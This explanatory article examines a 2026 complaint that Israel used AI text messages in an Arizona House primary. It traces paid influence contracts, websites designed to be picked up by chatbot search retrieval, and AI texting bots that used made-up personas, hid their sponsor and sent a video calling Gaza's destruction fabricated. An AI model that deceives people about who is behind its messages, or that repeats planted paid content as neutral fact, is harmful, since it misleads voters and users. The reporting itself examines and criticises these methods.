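# The 2026 complaint that Israel used AI to interfere in an Arizona Democratic primary

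## The race, the people and the accusation

In June 2026 Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives, filed a complaint with the office of Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes. He alleged that Israel was interfering in his district's Democratic primary by funding text messages that used artificial intelligence to persuade voters. In a video about the filing, he said the sender was Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump whose firm works for the Israeli government. According to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG*, Newkirk wanted Mayes to investigate and ensure that the texts did not influence the election.

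Democrats chose their candidate for the November election in a primary on 21 July 2026. Newkirk lost by a wide margin to Greg Stanton, the sitting member, who kept the seat in November. Newkirk told David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, that he had heard nothing back about the complaint by about mid-July. Dayen also asked the attorney general's office about its status and got no response. As far as is publicly known, Mayes had neither answered the complaint nor opened an investigation by early December 2026.

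### The candidates and the district

Newkirk, who was 45 at the time of the primary, is an organiser by trade. Our Revolution, a group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, endorsed him. Its endorsement page, *Kai Newkirk for Congress in Arizona's 4th District*, traces his career from the anti-war movement after 11 September 2001 through union work to Democracy Spring, a group that used civil disobedience to protest against money in politics. He is a democratic socialist who supports higher taxes on wealth and public provision of goods such as health care. He co-chairs the Arizona Democratic Party's Progressive Council.

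He was politically active on Israel well before any texts arrived. Police arrested him in the autumn of 2023 at the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, where he and others were demanding that Kelly push for a ceasefire in Gaza. In the 2024 presidential primary he organised a protest vote against Joe Biden over the war. Arizona Agenda, a local politics newsletter, reports both episodes and says he entered the congressional race 12 days before the deadline to submit 1,374 voters' signatures. He submitted more than 2,100. His *Statement of Candidacy* (2026), the form candidates file with the Federal Election Commission, is dated 8 March.

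Stanton, 56, was mayor of Phoenix from 2012 to 2018 and has sat in the House since January 2019. No Democrat had ever run against him in a primary. He belongs to the party's moderate, business-friendly wing and sits on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His biography, reproduced in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona CD-4 election* (2026), describes him as someone who works with both parties to get things done. Newkirk called him a "corporate Democrat". Besides criticizing Stanton over Israel, Newkirk attacked his vote for the Laken Riley Act, which requires the detention of undocumented immigrants accused of certain crimes, and what he saw as a timid response to Trump. Still, Newkirk said repeatedly that he would support Stanton if Stanton won.

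Stanton and Newkirk never debated each other. Stanton accepted none of the interview dates Arizona's public broadcaster offered him, and he missed the debate on 27 May. His campaign told Axios that he had been visiting an immigration detention centre in Texas and campaigning in Tucson (*Stanton faces progressive challenge from Newkirk in Democratic primary*, 2026). So while there are hours of Newkirk talking about Israel, Stanton's side of the argument comes almost entirely from his votes and written statements.

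Arizona's 4th Congressional District lies entirely within Maricopa County and includes Tempe and parts of Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler. Forecasters rated it safe for the Democrats, but Cronkite News (2026) reported that registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats there by about 10,000, that 35% of voters belonged to neither party, and that Stanton had won by only 7 percentage points in 2024. Political scientists told the outlet that the district was a poor place for a challenge from the left. However, five House Democrats had lost primaries in 2026 by early July, three of them to progressive rivals, which made an upset in Arizona seem less far-fetched.

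Newkirk addressed the complaint to Mayes, the state's elected chief legal officer and also a Democrat. Mayes took office in January 2023 and won a second term in November 2026, so she has been responsible for the complaint throughout. Her office had dealt with AI before. She announced a warning letter to a company over calls that allegedly imitated the president's voice and discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI Robocallers*). In January 2026 her office opened an investigation of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, over sexual images made without consent.

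### Why Israel divided them

Democrats across the country were splitting over Israel in the summer of 2026. On 15 July, six days before the Arizona primary, the House voted on an amendment to remove $3.3 billion in aid to Israel from a spending bill. It failed by 314 votes to 104, but more than half of House Democrats supported it. *More than half of House Democrats vote to cut Israel aid* (Mascaro, 2026) called this the clearest sign yet that support for Israel in both parties was breaking down. It also cited a poll from that month in which about half of Democrats said Israel had committed genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. Some human rights organisations and a United Nations commission make the same accusation, which Israel and the US government deny.

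In a May interview on Arizona PBS's *Congressional District 4 candidate* (2026), Newkirk called Stanton complicit in genocide and war crimes, and the host, Ted Simons, interrupted to make clear that the charge was Newkirk's own. In Zeteo's *Socialist Arizona Candidate Says Israel Is Interfering in His Election*, Newkirk called Stanton's record on Gaza "morally disqualifying". Newkirk's platform would end all military aid and arms sales to Israel.

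One of the votes he held against Stanton concerned the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide in The Hague. In June 2024 the House passed a bill to impose sanctions on the court for seeking arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. ProPublica's *House Vote 242* records a vote of 247 to 155, with Stanton among the 42 Democrats in favour. The Biden White House had strongly opposed the bill, according to Jewish Insider's *42 House Democrats join Republicans in support of ICC sanctions* (2024). Stanton missed another House vote on sanctions in January 2025, but stated in the Congressional Record's *Illegitimate Court Counteraction Act* (2025) that he would have voted yes.

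Newkirk was right about Stanton's vote, but it was not unusual among Arizona Democrats. Ruben Gallego, now a senator, voted for the 2024 bill, and Yassamin Ansari, whom Newkirk cited approvingly on immigration, voted for the 2025 one. In his note, Stanton gives no reason for his position except consistency with his earlier vote.

Dayen reported that Stanton kept voting to send military aid without conditions and criticised Biden for briefly holding back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs. Stanton also voted against the July 2026 amendment and explained that vote at length in a statement from his office. He argued that the amendment would weaken the United States against Iran and would cut humanitarian aid, refugee resettlement and peace-building programmes along with the weapons money. J Street, a liberal group that had itself criticised how Israel used American weapons, also opposed the amendment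 as overly broad. Stanton voted against the whole bill too, because it shrank the State Department.

In the same statement, Stanton criticised the Israeli government more harshly than Newkirk's account of him suggests. He accused Benjamin Netanyahu's government of misusing American weapons and tolerating violence by settlers, and said he hoped Netanyahu would lose the coming election. He also wrote that American taxpayers should stop subsidising Israel's defence budget when the current aid agreement runs out in 2028, and that Israel should then buy its weapons as most allies do. The Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's earlier *Stanton Statement on Recent Violence in the West Bank* condemned settlers' attacks on Palestinians as terrorism. He had also already backed a ceasefire in Gaza, though Newkirk dismissed his call as weak and conditional. By July 2026, both candidates wanted the subsidy to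 end, but they disagreed about when, whether to keep selling weapons to Israel at all, and what to call the war.

### AIPAC, the Israeli government and foreign agents

Newkirk attributed Stanton's votes to money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). AIPAC is an American lobbying group funded by Americans and is not part of the Israeli government. It argues for close relations with Israel, endorses candidates and helps pay for their campaigns.

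How much AIPAC gave Stanton depends on what one counts. Dayen found $6,000 in direct contributions during this election cycle. Newkirk put the total at over $300,000 and called AIPAC Stanton's top contributor, in a post quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Greg Stanton beats socialist challenger in Arizona House primary*. AIPAC ranks first only if one adds its individual donors' gifts to its own.

Newkirk told Dayen that his complaint was about "a foreign government—not AIPAC but Israel." AIPAC's usual election tactics also look quite different from the texts. Fortune (2026) reported that the advertisements supporting AIPAC's preferred candidate in the Michigan Senate primary featured manufacturing and Barack Obama, and never mentioned Israel. The texts Newkirk received opened with a question about whether he had a minute to discuss the relationship between the United States and Israel.

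The link to the Israeli government is Parscale, who ran the digital side of Trump's 2016 campaign and later managed the 2020 one. He owns Clock Tower X, a firm that has contracts with Israel and is a registered foreign agent. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, a foreign agent is someone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client. The law requires agents to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work, so registration does not imply spying or other wrongdoing. *FARA #7649 $9M + #7652 $900K + #7653 $4.1M*, an investigation by DanksterIntel for an advocacy group that campaigns against this kind of spending, dates Clock Tower X's registration to 18 September 2025.

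*Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) later used such disclosures to trace payments from Israel through Parscale to a group of right-wing businesses. Parscale also built a network of paid influencers to shore up support for Israel, according to a *Time* investigation summarised in ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). Much of this work was aimed at conservatives, so a Democratic primary in Tempe is not an obvious place to find it.

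### Who paid, whether AI wrote the texts, and whether they were interference

Newkirk's accusation contains several claims in one sentence, and some could be true while others are false. Israel could have paid for texts that office staff wrote. AI could have written the texts for a private client with no government involved. Israel could also have paid for AI-written texts as part of a campaign unrelated to the contest between Newkirk and Stanton.

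Documents can largely show whether Israel paid for the texts, because FARA requires agents to disclose their contracts and spending. A contract between Israel and Parscale's firm is not quite enough, because one also has to show that the money reached whoever sent the messages, which arrived under the name "Friends for Peace" rather than Israel or Clock Tower X. A month after Newkirk complained, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reported that Israel had funded AI-generated texts as part of a campaign to improve its image among American voters. ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) relayed the findings.

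**Did AI write the messages?** Newkirk told Dayen that the exchange "seemed like an AI chatbot". A chatbot is a program that reads what a person types and answers in ordinary language. Current chatbots compose each reply with a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, while older, simpler ones pick from answers that people wrote beforehand. A recipient can find it hard to tell these apart, or to distinguish either from a worker with a good script. Some services also combine software with staff who approve or correct its messages. Newkirk's impression was a good reason to ask whether AI was involved, but answering that requires information from the company that ran the conversations or tests of how the sender behaved.

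Whether this was interference in the election may depend more on what the word means than on the facts. In a loose sense, a foreign government interferes whenever it pays to change voters' minds about something they are about to vote on, and Newkirk spoke of Israel "intervening in our politics to mold public opinion". In a stricter sense, the government would have to aim at the contest itself, for instance by urging people to vote for Stanton or by sending more texts to this district because Newkirk was running there. What the law forbids may not match either sense.

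On the stricter reading, the early evidence is thin. The texts had been circulating since 2025, months before Newkirk became a candidate, and KLCC's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026) describes them as reaching millions of Americans. That fits poorly with a plan built around one Arizona House seat, though the senders could still have sent more texts where Israel was a live issue. Newkirk told Dayen that the texts appeared to turn up more in such primaries, and he suggested elsewhere that the senders "may be targeting" areas where AIPAC was more invested. This was a guess, as his tentative wording indicated. Records of how many texts went to each district, and when, would show whether he was right.

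## Israel's paid campaigns aimed at Americans, 2024 to 2026

Israel had faced a similar accusation two years before Newkirk made his. In late May 2024 OpenAI and Meta announced that they had shut down fake accounts belonging to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. A week later four Israeli officials told the *New York Times* that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles Israel's ties with Jews abroad, had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The reporters also drew on documents about the operation, according to AllSides' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* (2024).

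OpenAI could see much of how STOIC used AI because the firm was using OpenAI's models. STOIC generated articles and comments about the war in Gaza and posted them on Facebook, Instagram, X and its own websites. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group. Some of the accounts posed as Jewish students or African Americans. The *Times* reported that hundreds of fake accounts wrote to members of Congress, especially Black Democrats such as Hakeem Jeffries, urging them to keep funding Israel's military.

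Few real people seem to have noticed the campaign. Meta counted about 500 followers for the Facebook pages and about 2,000 for the Instagram accounts. OpenAI disclosed five influence operations that month, including STOIC's, and rated none above the second level of a six-level impact scale.

The ministry denied any involvement or connection to STOIC. OpenAI and Meta blamed the firm without naming a client, so the case against the Israeli government depends on the officials and documents behind the *Times* report. That evidence is decent but weaker than a signed contract. Hidden advocacy of this kind predates ChatGPT. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in 2009 an official at Israel's Foreign Ministry described a team of paid writers who would promote Israel on social media in English and other languages and did not have to reveal whom they worked for.

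Clock Tower X, Parscale's firm, is much easier to investigate because, as a registered agent, it files its contracts with the Justice Department, along with copies of its articles and emails. These public filings show that Israel pays the firm, and the department's index of them lists the client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". It is harder to tell how much Israel has paid, what the money bought, and whether the people who received the messages could see who was behind them.

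### What Clock Tower X agreed to do

Parscale's firm took over from SKDK, a Democratic public relations company co-founded by Joe Biden's former communications chief, Anita Dunn. SKDK signed a $600,000 contract with Israel's Foreign Ministry in April 2025. According to *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025), the plans included automated accounts that would "flood the zone" with pro-Israel posts. SKDK denied doing that part of the work and ended the contract.

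Clock Tower X quickly took over from SKDK. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, reported that Clock Tower X drafted its contract on 27 August 2025, two days before SKDK deregistered. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) gives the signing date as 8 September. YAC News is a small outlet that drafted the article with help from an AI model, but its date fits the registration ten days later.

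Israel's Foreign Ministry buys publicity through the government's advertising agency, LaPam, which engaged Havas Media, part of a French advertising group. Havas's German branch, in Frankfurt, then hired Clock Tower X, in Medina, Ohio, which pays other American firms. Although the German branch pays Clock Tower X, the contract names Israel as the supervising entity, and Clock Tower X's main contact was Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry.

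Under the September 2025 terms, Havas would pay $1.5 million a month for four months, through December. Each month, Clock Tower X would make at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio clips and articles, plus 5,000 variations on them. At least 80% had to suit Gen Z (roughly, people in their teens and twenties) on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The firm also promised at least 50 million paid impressions a month, counting each time an advertisement appeared on a screen as one impression. It also promised to contribute matching funds of its own, which is unusual for a contractor.

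The contract capped the average price at $2 per thousand impressions, so the monthly minimum of 50 million would cost less than $100,000, under 7% of what Havas was paying. The rest must have gone to other work or to advertising well beyond the minimum.

The stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, but the terms suggest something broader. Clock Tower X had to deliver a report on culture, demographics and public sentiment within 30 days. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* found that Israel would judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached. According to ynet, a Foreign Ministry official told *Time* that another aim was to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. Parscale also acknowledged that aim but denied ever working against Trump's policies.

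By the spring of 2026, some of the material was plainly written for Trump's supporters. On 22 April, a sender called "The Truth about Iran" emailed out a new video with talk of "Peace through Strength" and "America First". Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy of the email on 29 May. The email includes a notice, in capital letters, that Clock Tower X was distributing it on behalf of the State of Israel.

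A US intelligence official told *Time* that the campaign was unusual because it targeted the president's own base instead of swing voters or the general public. If the texts Newkirk received came from the same campaign, Clock Tower X had widened its audience, which its broad brief and growing budget would easily have allowed.

**Salem Media.** In one clause, Parscale promised the "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". Salem is a conservative Christian company with 82 radio stations, websites including Townhall and RedState, and shows by commentators such as Hugh Hewitt. Parscale is its chief strategy officer, so he was promising a foreign client access to his own employer.

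The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging* warned that the wording could blur the line between a host's own views and paid ones. Broadcasters usually mark sponsored segments, and "integration" might mean ordinary marked advertising or something less visible. The reported spending so far supports ordinary advertising. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet found that Clock Tower X spent over $500,000 on advertisements through Salem Media Representatives, a Salem subsidiary, and that Salem's vice president for communications, Ashley Evdokimo, had registered as a foreign agent for Israel in October 2025 as part of Parscale's team.

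Neither finding shows that Israel influenced what any Salem host said. Many of those hosts supported Israel long before the contract, so pro-Israel commentary on a Salem show is weak evidence of such influence. Salem could settle the question by explaining how it handled the clause, but it did not respond to questions from Responsible Statecraft, The American Conservative and the Washington Examiner.

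Clock Tower X was one of three newly formed American firms that registered in September 2025 to work for Israel through Havas, with contracts worth at least $10 million in total. Another, Show Faith by Works, promised what it called the largest "Geofencing and Christian Targeting campaign in US History". Geofencing means sending advertisements to phones inside a mapped area, in this case around churches. Israel was also paying influencers through Bridges Partners, which led the Quincy Institute and the watchdog group Public Citizen to ask the Justice Department to make the company name the influencers.

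### Reconciling $6 million with $46.5 million

Reports on Clock Tower X give very different totals, partly because some count what Israel agreed to pay and others count what it had already paid. The first figure, $6 million, is the sum of the four monthly fees in the September contract.

On 26 December 2025 the firm filed an update, which reporters interpreted in two ways. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, took it to mean that the contract's value had risen from $6 million to $9 million. The Washington Examiner instead described a newer contract, following the original monthly payments, for a lump sum of $6 million plus an advertising budget of $3 million. On that reading, the $9 million was in addition to the original $6 million, for a total of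 $15 million.

The second reading fits the later evidence better. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet found in a spring 2026 filing that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas on Israel's behalf, which is more than a contract worth $9 million in total could account for. However, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported in April that Israel had paid $9 million and had recently renewed the contract, so the renewal might explain the difference.

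The next agreement tripled the original monthly rate. On 7 June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed an order from Havas, dated 2 June, that set fees of $4.5 million a month for "Digital Advertising" from April to October, or $31.5 million over seven months. April and May had already ended when Havas issued the order. The order is a schedule of fees, so it does not establish that Havas made all seven payments or that Clock Tower X spent the money.

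Seven weeks later, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) put the contract at $46.5 million. This figure most likely comes from adding the $15 million received to the $31.5 million scheduled, which gives exactly that total. If so, it combines money Israel had paid with money it had promised, and it would count some money twice if any of the first $15 million was for April or later. It is a fair estimate of the whole arrangement's value up to October 2026, but not of the amount Israel has spent.

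Only part of the $46.5 million was for influencing chatbots, although Drop Site presents it as a contract to influence AI systems. The original contract covered videos, paid impressions and radio as well as websites, and every line of the June order is for digital advertising. The public figures don't include the share that went to the websites. It could be quite small, because producing hundreds of blog posts costs far less than running tens of millions of dollars' worth of advertisements.

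Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the $15 million it received early on to Republican digital companies and other allies of Parscale, according to Cleveland-Stout and Sweet. The recipients included a firm belonging to the Republican strategist Mike Shields and SparkFire, the AI company that ran the text conversations. None of the people or firms involved responded to the reporters.

Clock Tower X accounts for a small share of Israel's public diplomacy budget, which was reportedly $150 million in 2025 and about $730 million in 2026. The original $6 million contract equals 4% of the 2025 budget, and the $31.5 million schedule is a little over 4% of the 2026 budget. But the campaign is large by the standards of registered foreign influence in the United States. Everything-PR, a trade publication, cites $214.6 million in disclosed spending connected to Israel from 2016 to 2025, or about $21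 million a year. Clock Tower X was due to receive about one and a half times that yearly average in seven months.

*Google's $45 Million Contract With Netanyahu's Office to Spread Israeli Propaganda* (Poulson and Fang, 2025) described an advertising campaign that Google ran for the Israeli prime minister's office. The campaign predates Clock Tower X's registration and is unrelated to Parscale's $46.5 million deal, though the two are easy to confuse.

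### How a website can change a chatbot's answer

In the September contract, Clock Tower X promised to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. This meant publishing material in the hope that chatbots would talk about Israel more favourably.

This could work in two ways, one of which is through training. A language model picks up its general picture of a subject from patterns across all its training text, much of which comes from the web. A new site's pages can be included in the next round of training if the developer's software collects them and doesn't filter them out. Any effect would be slow and hard to trace, because a few hundred articles would be a small share of everything on the web about Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to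 advocate for Israel* (2025) guessed that this was the plan.

The other, faster way is through search. When a user asks about current events, many chatbots look things up before they answer. The software turns the question into search terms, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software then gives the model passages from a few of those pages, and the model uses them to write a reply, often with links. This doesn't change the model. A publisher whose page is among those few can influence an answer the same day, but loses that influence when the page drops in the rankings.

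Parscale's team seems to have worked mainly on the second. The contract called for monthly search engine optimisation (designing pages so that search engines rank them higher) using software from Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm is an investor. According to Axios, the team built a mock AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tidy structure did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim was to make information easier for these systems to retrieve.

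Drop Site calls the practice "LLM poisoning", a term that normally refers to planting misleading text in the training data of a large language model (LLM). Stouffer describes something much closer to ordinary efforts to get a web page to the top of Google's search results.

Poulson counted nine Clock Tower X brands in the filings by January 2026, including a video channel, and the Washington Examiner found at least 11 websites in March. Each site has its own subject. Econora covers trade, Culturavia covers religion and culture, Justorium covers law, and Allyvia covers how Americans benefit from the alliance with Israel. Every site carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of Israel, though at first glance they look like independent organisations.

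The network's articles cover subjects well beyond antisemitism. Shaw reported in April that within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, the network was publishing articles that said Iranians had celebrated the bombing. A Justorium article accused Wikipedia's editors of coordinated bias against Israel. Another, on a site called Cognitura, linked opposition to American data centres with anti-Israel activism and Chinese money.

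A May 2026 article on the site FactSignal closely follows Market Brew's method. It argues that reports of famine in Gaza went beyond the evidence. It has a table of contents, a list of key takeaways, short numbered sections and footnotes, a format designed to make software treat it as reliable. One footnote links to a document on an Israeli government website, so Israel was paying for an article that cited its own government as a source.

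Drop Site found that most of the sites averaged only a few hundred unique visitors a month. Low traffic matters less if the sites are meant to supply content to chatbots, which may repeat it to their users.

Early tests found no evidence that chatbots used the sites. In March 2026, the Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to cite them. Axios then asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language taken from one of the sites, which should have made a citation more likely, but ChatGPT cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios it was seeing success but declined to provide data.

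Drop Site got a different result in July when it asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would be good for the United States. According to YAC News, Perplexity answered yes and gave Allyvia as its top source. YAC News also lists Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that have cited Israel's paid material, but gives less detail about what it was asked.

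At least one chatbot has relied on a Clock Tower X site, but Drop Site's claim that the campaign "is working" needs more evidence. The question put to Perplexity closely matched Allyvia's whole subject, which gave the site an unusually good chance of ranking high. Perplexity might also have answered yes without Allyvia, since plenty of American politicians and think tanks say the same thing. A better test would be to ask the same chatbot many neutral questions, with and without the sites in its search results, and compare the answers. At Drop Site's request, disinformation experts reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data, and they thought the effort was succeeding. Their opinion is still far from enough to support Drop Site's conclusion that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to receive manipulated answers.

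The Perplexity test showed that even if Clock Tower X labels every page correctly, readers may not see the label when an AI tool uses the page as a source. Allyvia's footer discloses who pays for the site, but Perplexity's answer did not, so a user who read only the answer would not have known that its main source was run on Israel's behalf.

Parscale defended the project to the Washington Examiner, saying that his filings were public, that the sites corrected false claims by Iran, and that the facts they published were in line with American policy. He also rejected the description "foreign influence campaign", but this is hard to reconcile with a contract that measures success by changes in sentiment. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at Public Citizen, said he had never heard of a lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results.

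**The Hanover Institute.** The best evidence that paid sites can get into chatbots' answers comes from a different Israeli project. The Jerusalem Post reported that the American advertising firm Piro took on a $100,000 order in July 2026 for what the contract called a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Piro, which also works for Israel through Havas, runs a supposed think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the institute published more than 100 AI-written articles in less than a month.

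Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity both referred to the institute's material when Politico tested them with neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. This is more convincing than Drop Site's single question because the chatbots did so without being steered towards a flattering answer. Piro's documents do not state that the aim was to influence language models, so the case for that intention rests on how the articles look. Parscale's firm had no part in the institute, so the result can't be credited to him.

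### Results and a new contractor

Americans' opinion of Israel worsened during these campaigns. In a Pew survey that Axios cited, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. An Israeli official complained to *Time* that the government had paid Parscale "lots of money" and that "things have only gotten worse". The survey provides no evidence that Clock Tower X had found a powerful way to change minds. The campaign may still have had some effect, since opinion might have fallen further without it, and the war with Iran began during this period.

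Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, reported that Starboard, a digital marketing company in Virginia, signed a $500,000 contract on 13 October 2026 and registered as a foreign agent on 28 October, less than a week before the midterm elections. Its client is LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv acting for Israel, so the contract does not go through Havas. Starboard sells access to a database that it says covers more than 25 million conservatives.

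The contract calls for a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot". Starboard will select an audience, measure its views, send it content and poll it to see what changed. One product is a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", which Shaw takes to mean the price of changing one person's mind about Israel. If Starboard does this properly, Israel will have a much better measure of persuasion than the impressions in Parscale's contract, which only count how often an advertisement appears on a screen.

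Newkirk complained about text messages, which voters could receive without ever visiting Allyvia, listening to a Salem station or asking a chatbot about Gaza. Evidence that Clock Tower X influenced Perplexity would therefore not show that it interfered in an Arizona primary. But the websites do provide one clue to where the texts came from. The name "Friends for Peace", which the texts gave as their sender, appears at the bottom of the copy of the FactSignal article in Clock Tower X's May filing, alongside links to eight sister sites.

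## The AI text conversations, from November 2025

Jessica, a mother in Alabama, got one of the Friends for Peace texts on the evening of 7 January 2026, five months before Newkirk complained about his. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*, published in February 2026, describes her exchange. The sender, "John with Friends for Peace", wrote that the group was gathering views on Israel and asked whether she had a moment to chat. The message ended with the opt-out instruction "Stop2End".

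Jessica describes her views as America First and is sceptical of the US relationship with Israel. She wondered whether she would regret sharing her opinions, but John reassured her and offered a "listening ear" for a sensitive subject. They exchanged messages over the next three days. John mainly argued that the relationship between the two countries was about "mutual benefit and shared interests".

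When Jessica said she got a lot of her news from X, John replied that networks of accounts there were posing as civilians in Gaza and that much of the content was fake. John added that she should always check her sources and sent her a link to a YouTube video from the channel Allies for Peace. The video described "Bombs, starvation, collapsed buildings" as "all fabricated content".

The video's claim is false. Aid agencies and satellite images have documented hunger and destruction in Gaza at length, and even an article on FactSignal, one of Clock Tower X's own sites, includes the concession that "Gaza faces real challenges". John's advice to check sources was sound, and fake accounts about the war do exist, some of which Israel had reportedly paid for in 2024. But within a few messages, John had moved from warning about social media to denying the war's effects, with a paid video as the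 evidence.

Responsible Statecraft does not report whether Jessica changed her mind.

### How the conversations worked

Other people had similar conversations. "Matt" asked Chantel, a Christian who is sceptical of Israel, where she got her information about Gaza. She named PBS and the *Guardian*, among others, and said her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views. A Californian called Nate refused to answer "Tom" until Tom explained where his own information came from. Tom sent him to Allyvia, the Clock Tower X site about the benefits of the alliance. "Sara" sent someone else a video called "Tunnels". It contains an edited clip from Joe Rogan's podcast in which the British commentator Douglas Murray talks about grenades and tunnel entrances in Gaza's hospitals.

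A persuader can use the casual-sounding question about news sources to learn which outlets a person trusts, then cast doubt on them and offer an alternative, as John did with X.

SparkFire, the company that ran the conversations, calls its main service the "flywheel". Cleveland-Stout and Sweet's investigation, also published by Responsible Statecraft as *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*, describes how it works. AI sends people personalised messages and analyses the conversations that follow. SparkFire stores the data and uses it to target further messages at the same person. The name presumably comes from the idea that each answer makes the next message more effective.

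Megan Iorio, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy rights group, told Responsible Statecraft that some replies summarised what the person had just written and then added a question or comment, apparently from a list written in advance. Seeming attentive in this way takes little effort, because only the summary has to be specific to the person and a client can approve everything else beforehand.

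Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist who received a text in June 2026, independently noticed the same pattern. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that the conversation felt circular because the sender kept rephrasing what she wrote and texting it back. Ynet, which relayed the *Journal*'s findings, also quotes Parscale as saying that one goal of gathering the answers was to learn people's biggest concerns about Israel, fight those concerns, and report the responses to the Israeli government.

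This fits a clause in Clock Tower X's contract that requires monthly "audience segmentation and sentiment analysis", or dividing the public into groups and tracking how each group feels. Group totals would be enough for that, and there is no public evidence that Israel received anyone's name or individual messages. But Chantel could not have known from the introduction that she might be telling a foreign government's contractor about her father.

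By 2026 American campaigns were using similar technology openly. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like candidates. The bots hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each one wants. The IONCandidate system builds its version of the candidate from an official platform, a voting record and approved messages, according to *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026).

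These services resemble SparkFire's, but a voter who texts with a candidate's bot knows which campaign is behind it. Convos, the company described in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, also encourages its customers to disclose in the first text that they use AI. Jessica, by contrast, got a man's first name and the name of an organisation that reporters could not find.

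### Numbers, names and scale

Responsible Statecraft collected dozens of examples, some in Spanish, sent to people in California, Florida, Texas, Wisconsin and elsewhere. The messages came from only four phone numbers, so one system almost certainly sent them all, using names such as John, Matt and Sara.

All the phone numbers the magazine identified used Voice over IP, or VoIP, which sends calls and texts over the internet instead of through a mobile carrier. VoIP lets one operator send many messages from a computer, and a VoIP number reveals little about the sender's location. Scammers often use it for those reasons, according to a Georgetown Law brief that the magazine cites, but so do many ordinary businesses. The use of VoIP therefore suggests bulk sending but does not identify the sender.

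Nobody outside the campaign knows where SparkFire got people's numbers. Iorio suggested that it could have bought lists from data brokers, which collect personal information and sell it by category, such as evangelicals in Texas or young Republicans. Another possible source is the Allies for Peace website, whose sign-up form required a phone number. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy of that form on 2 June. However, people who had signed up would probably have recognised the name, and most of the recipients who spoke to Responsible Statecraft were confused about who was contacting them and why.

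Many of those recipients were sceptical of Israel. The senders may have been looking for sceptics, but sceptics may also have been more likely to complain to a magazine critical of US policy towards Israel. The known recipients include an America First conservative, a *Guardian* reader, a student in Indiana, a Jewish artist and a democratic socialist running for Congress. They are much more varied than the young conservatives at whom Parscale aimed much of his other work, and they fit a broad mailing better than a carefully chosen list.

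The first texts, in November 2025, came from senders calling themselves "Partners in Peace". The National Collegiate Honors Council, an American education organisation, oversees a real programme of that name with the Nobel Peace Center. The council told Responsible Statecraft that it had received an influx of calls about the texts and had nothing to do with them. In mid-December the senders began calling themselves "Friends for Peace", possibly because of the confusion, though there is no direct evidence of that. In one conversation the sender admitted that they "use different names".

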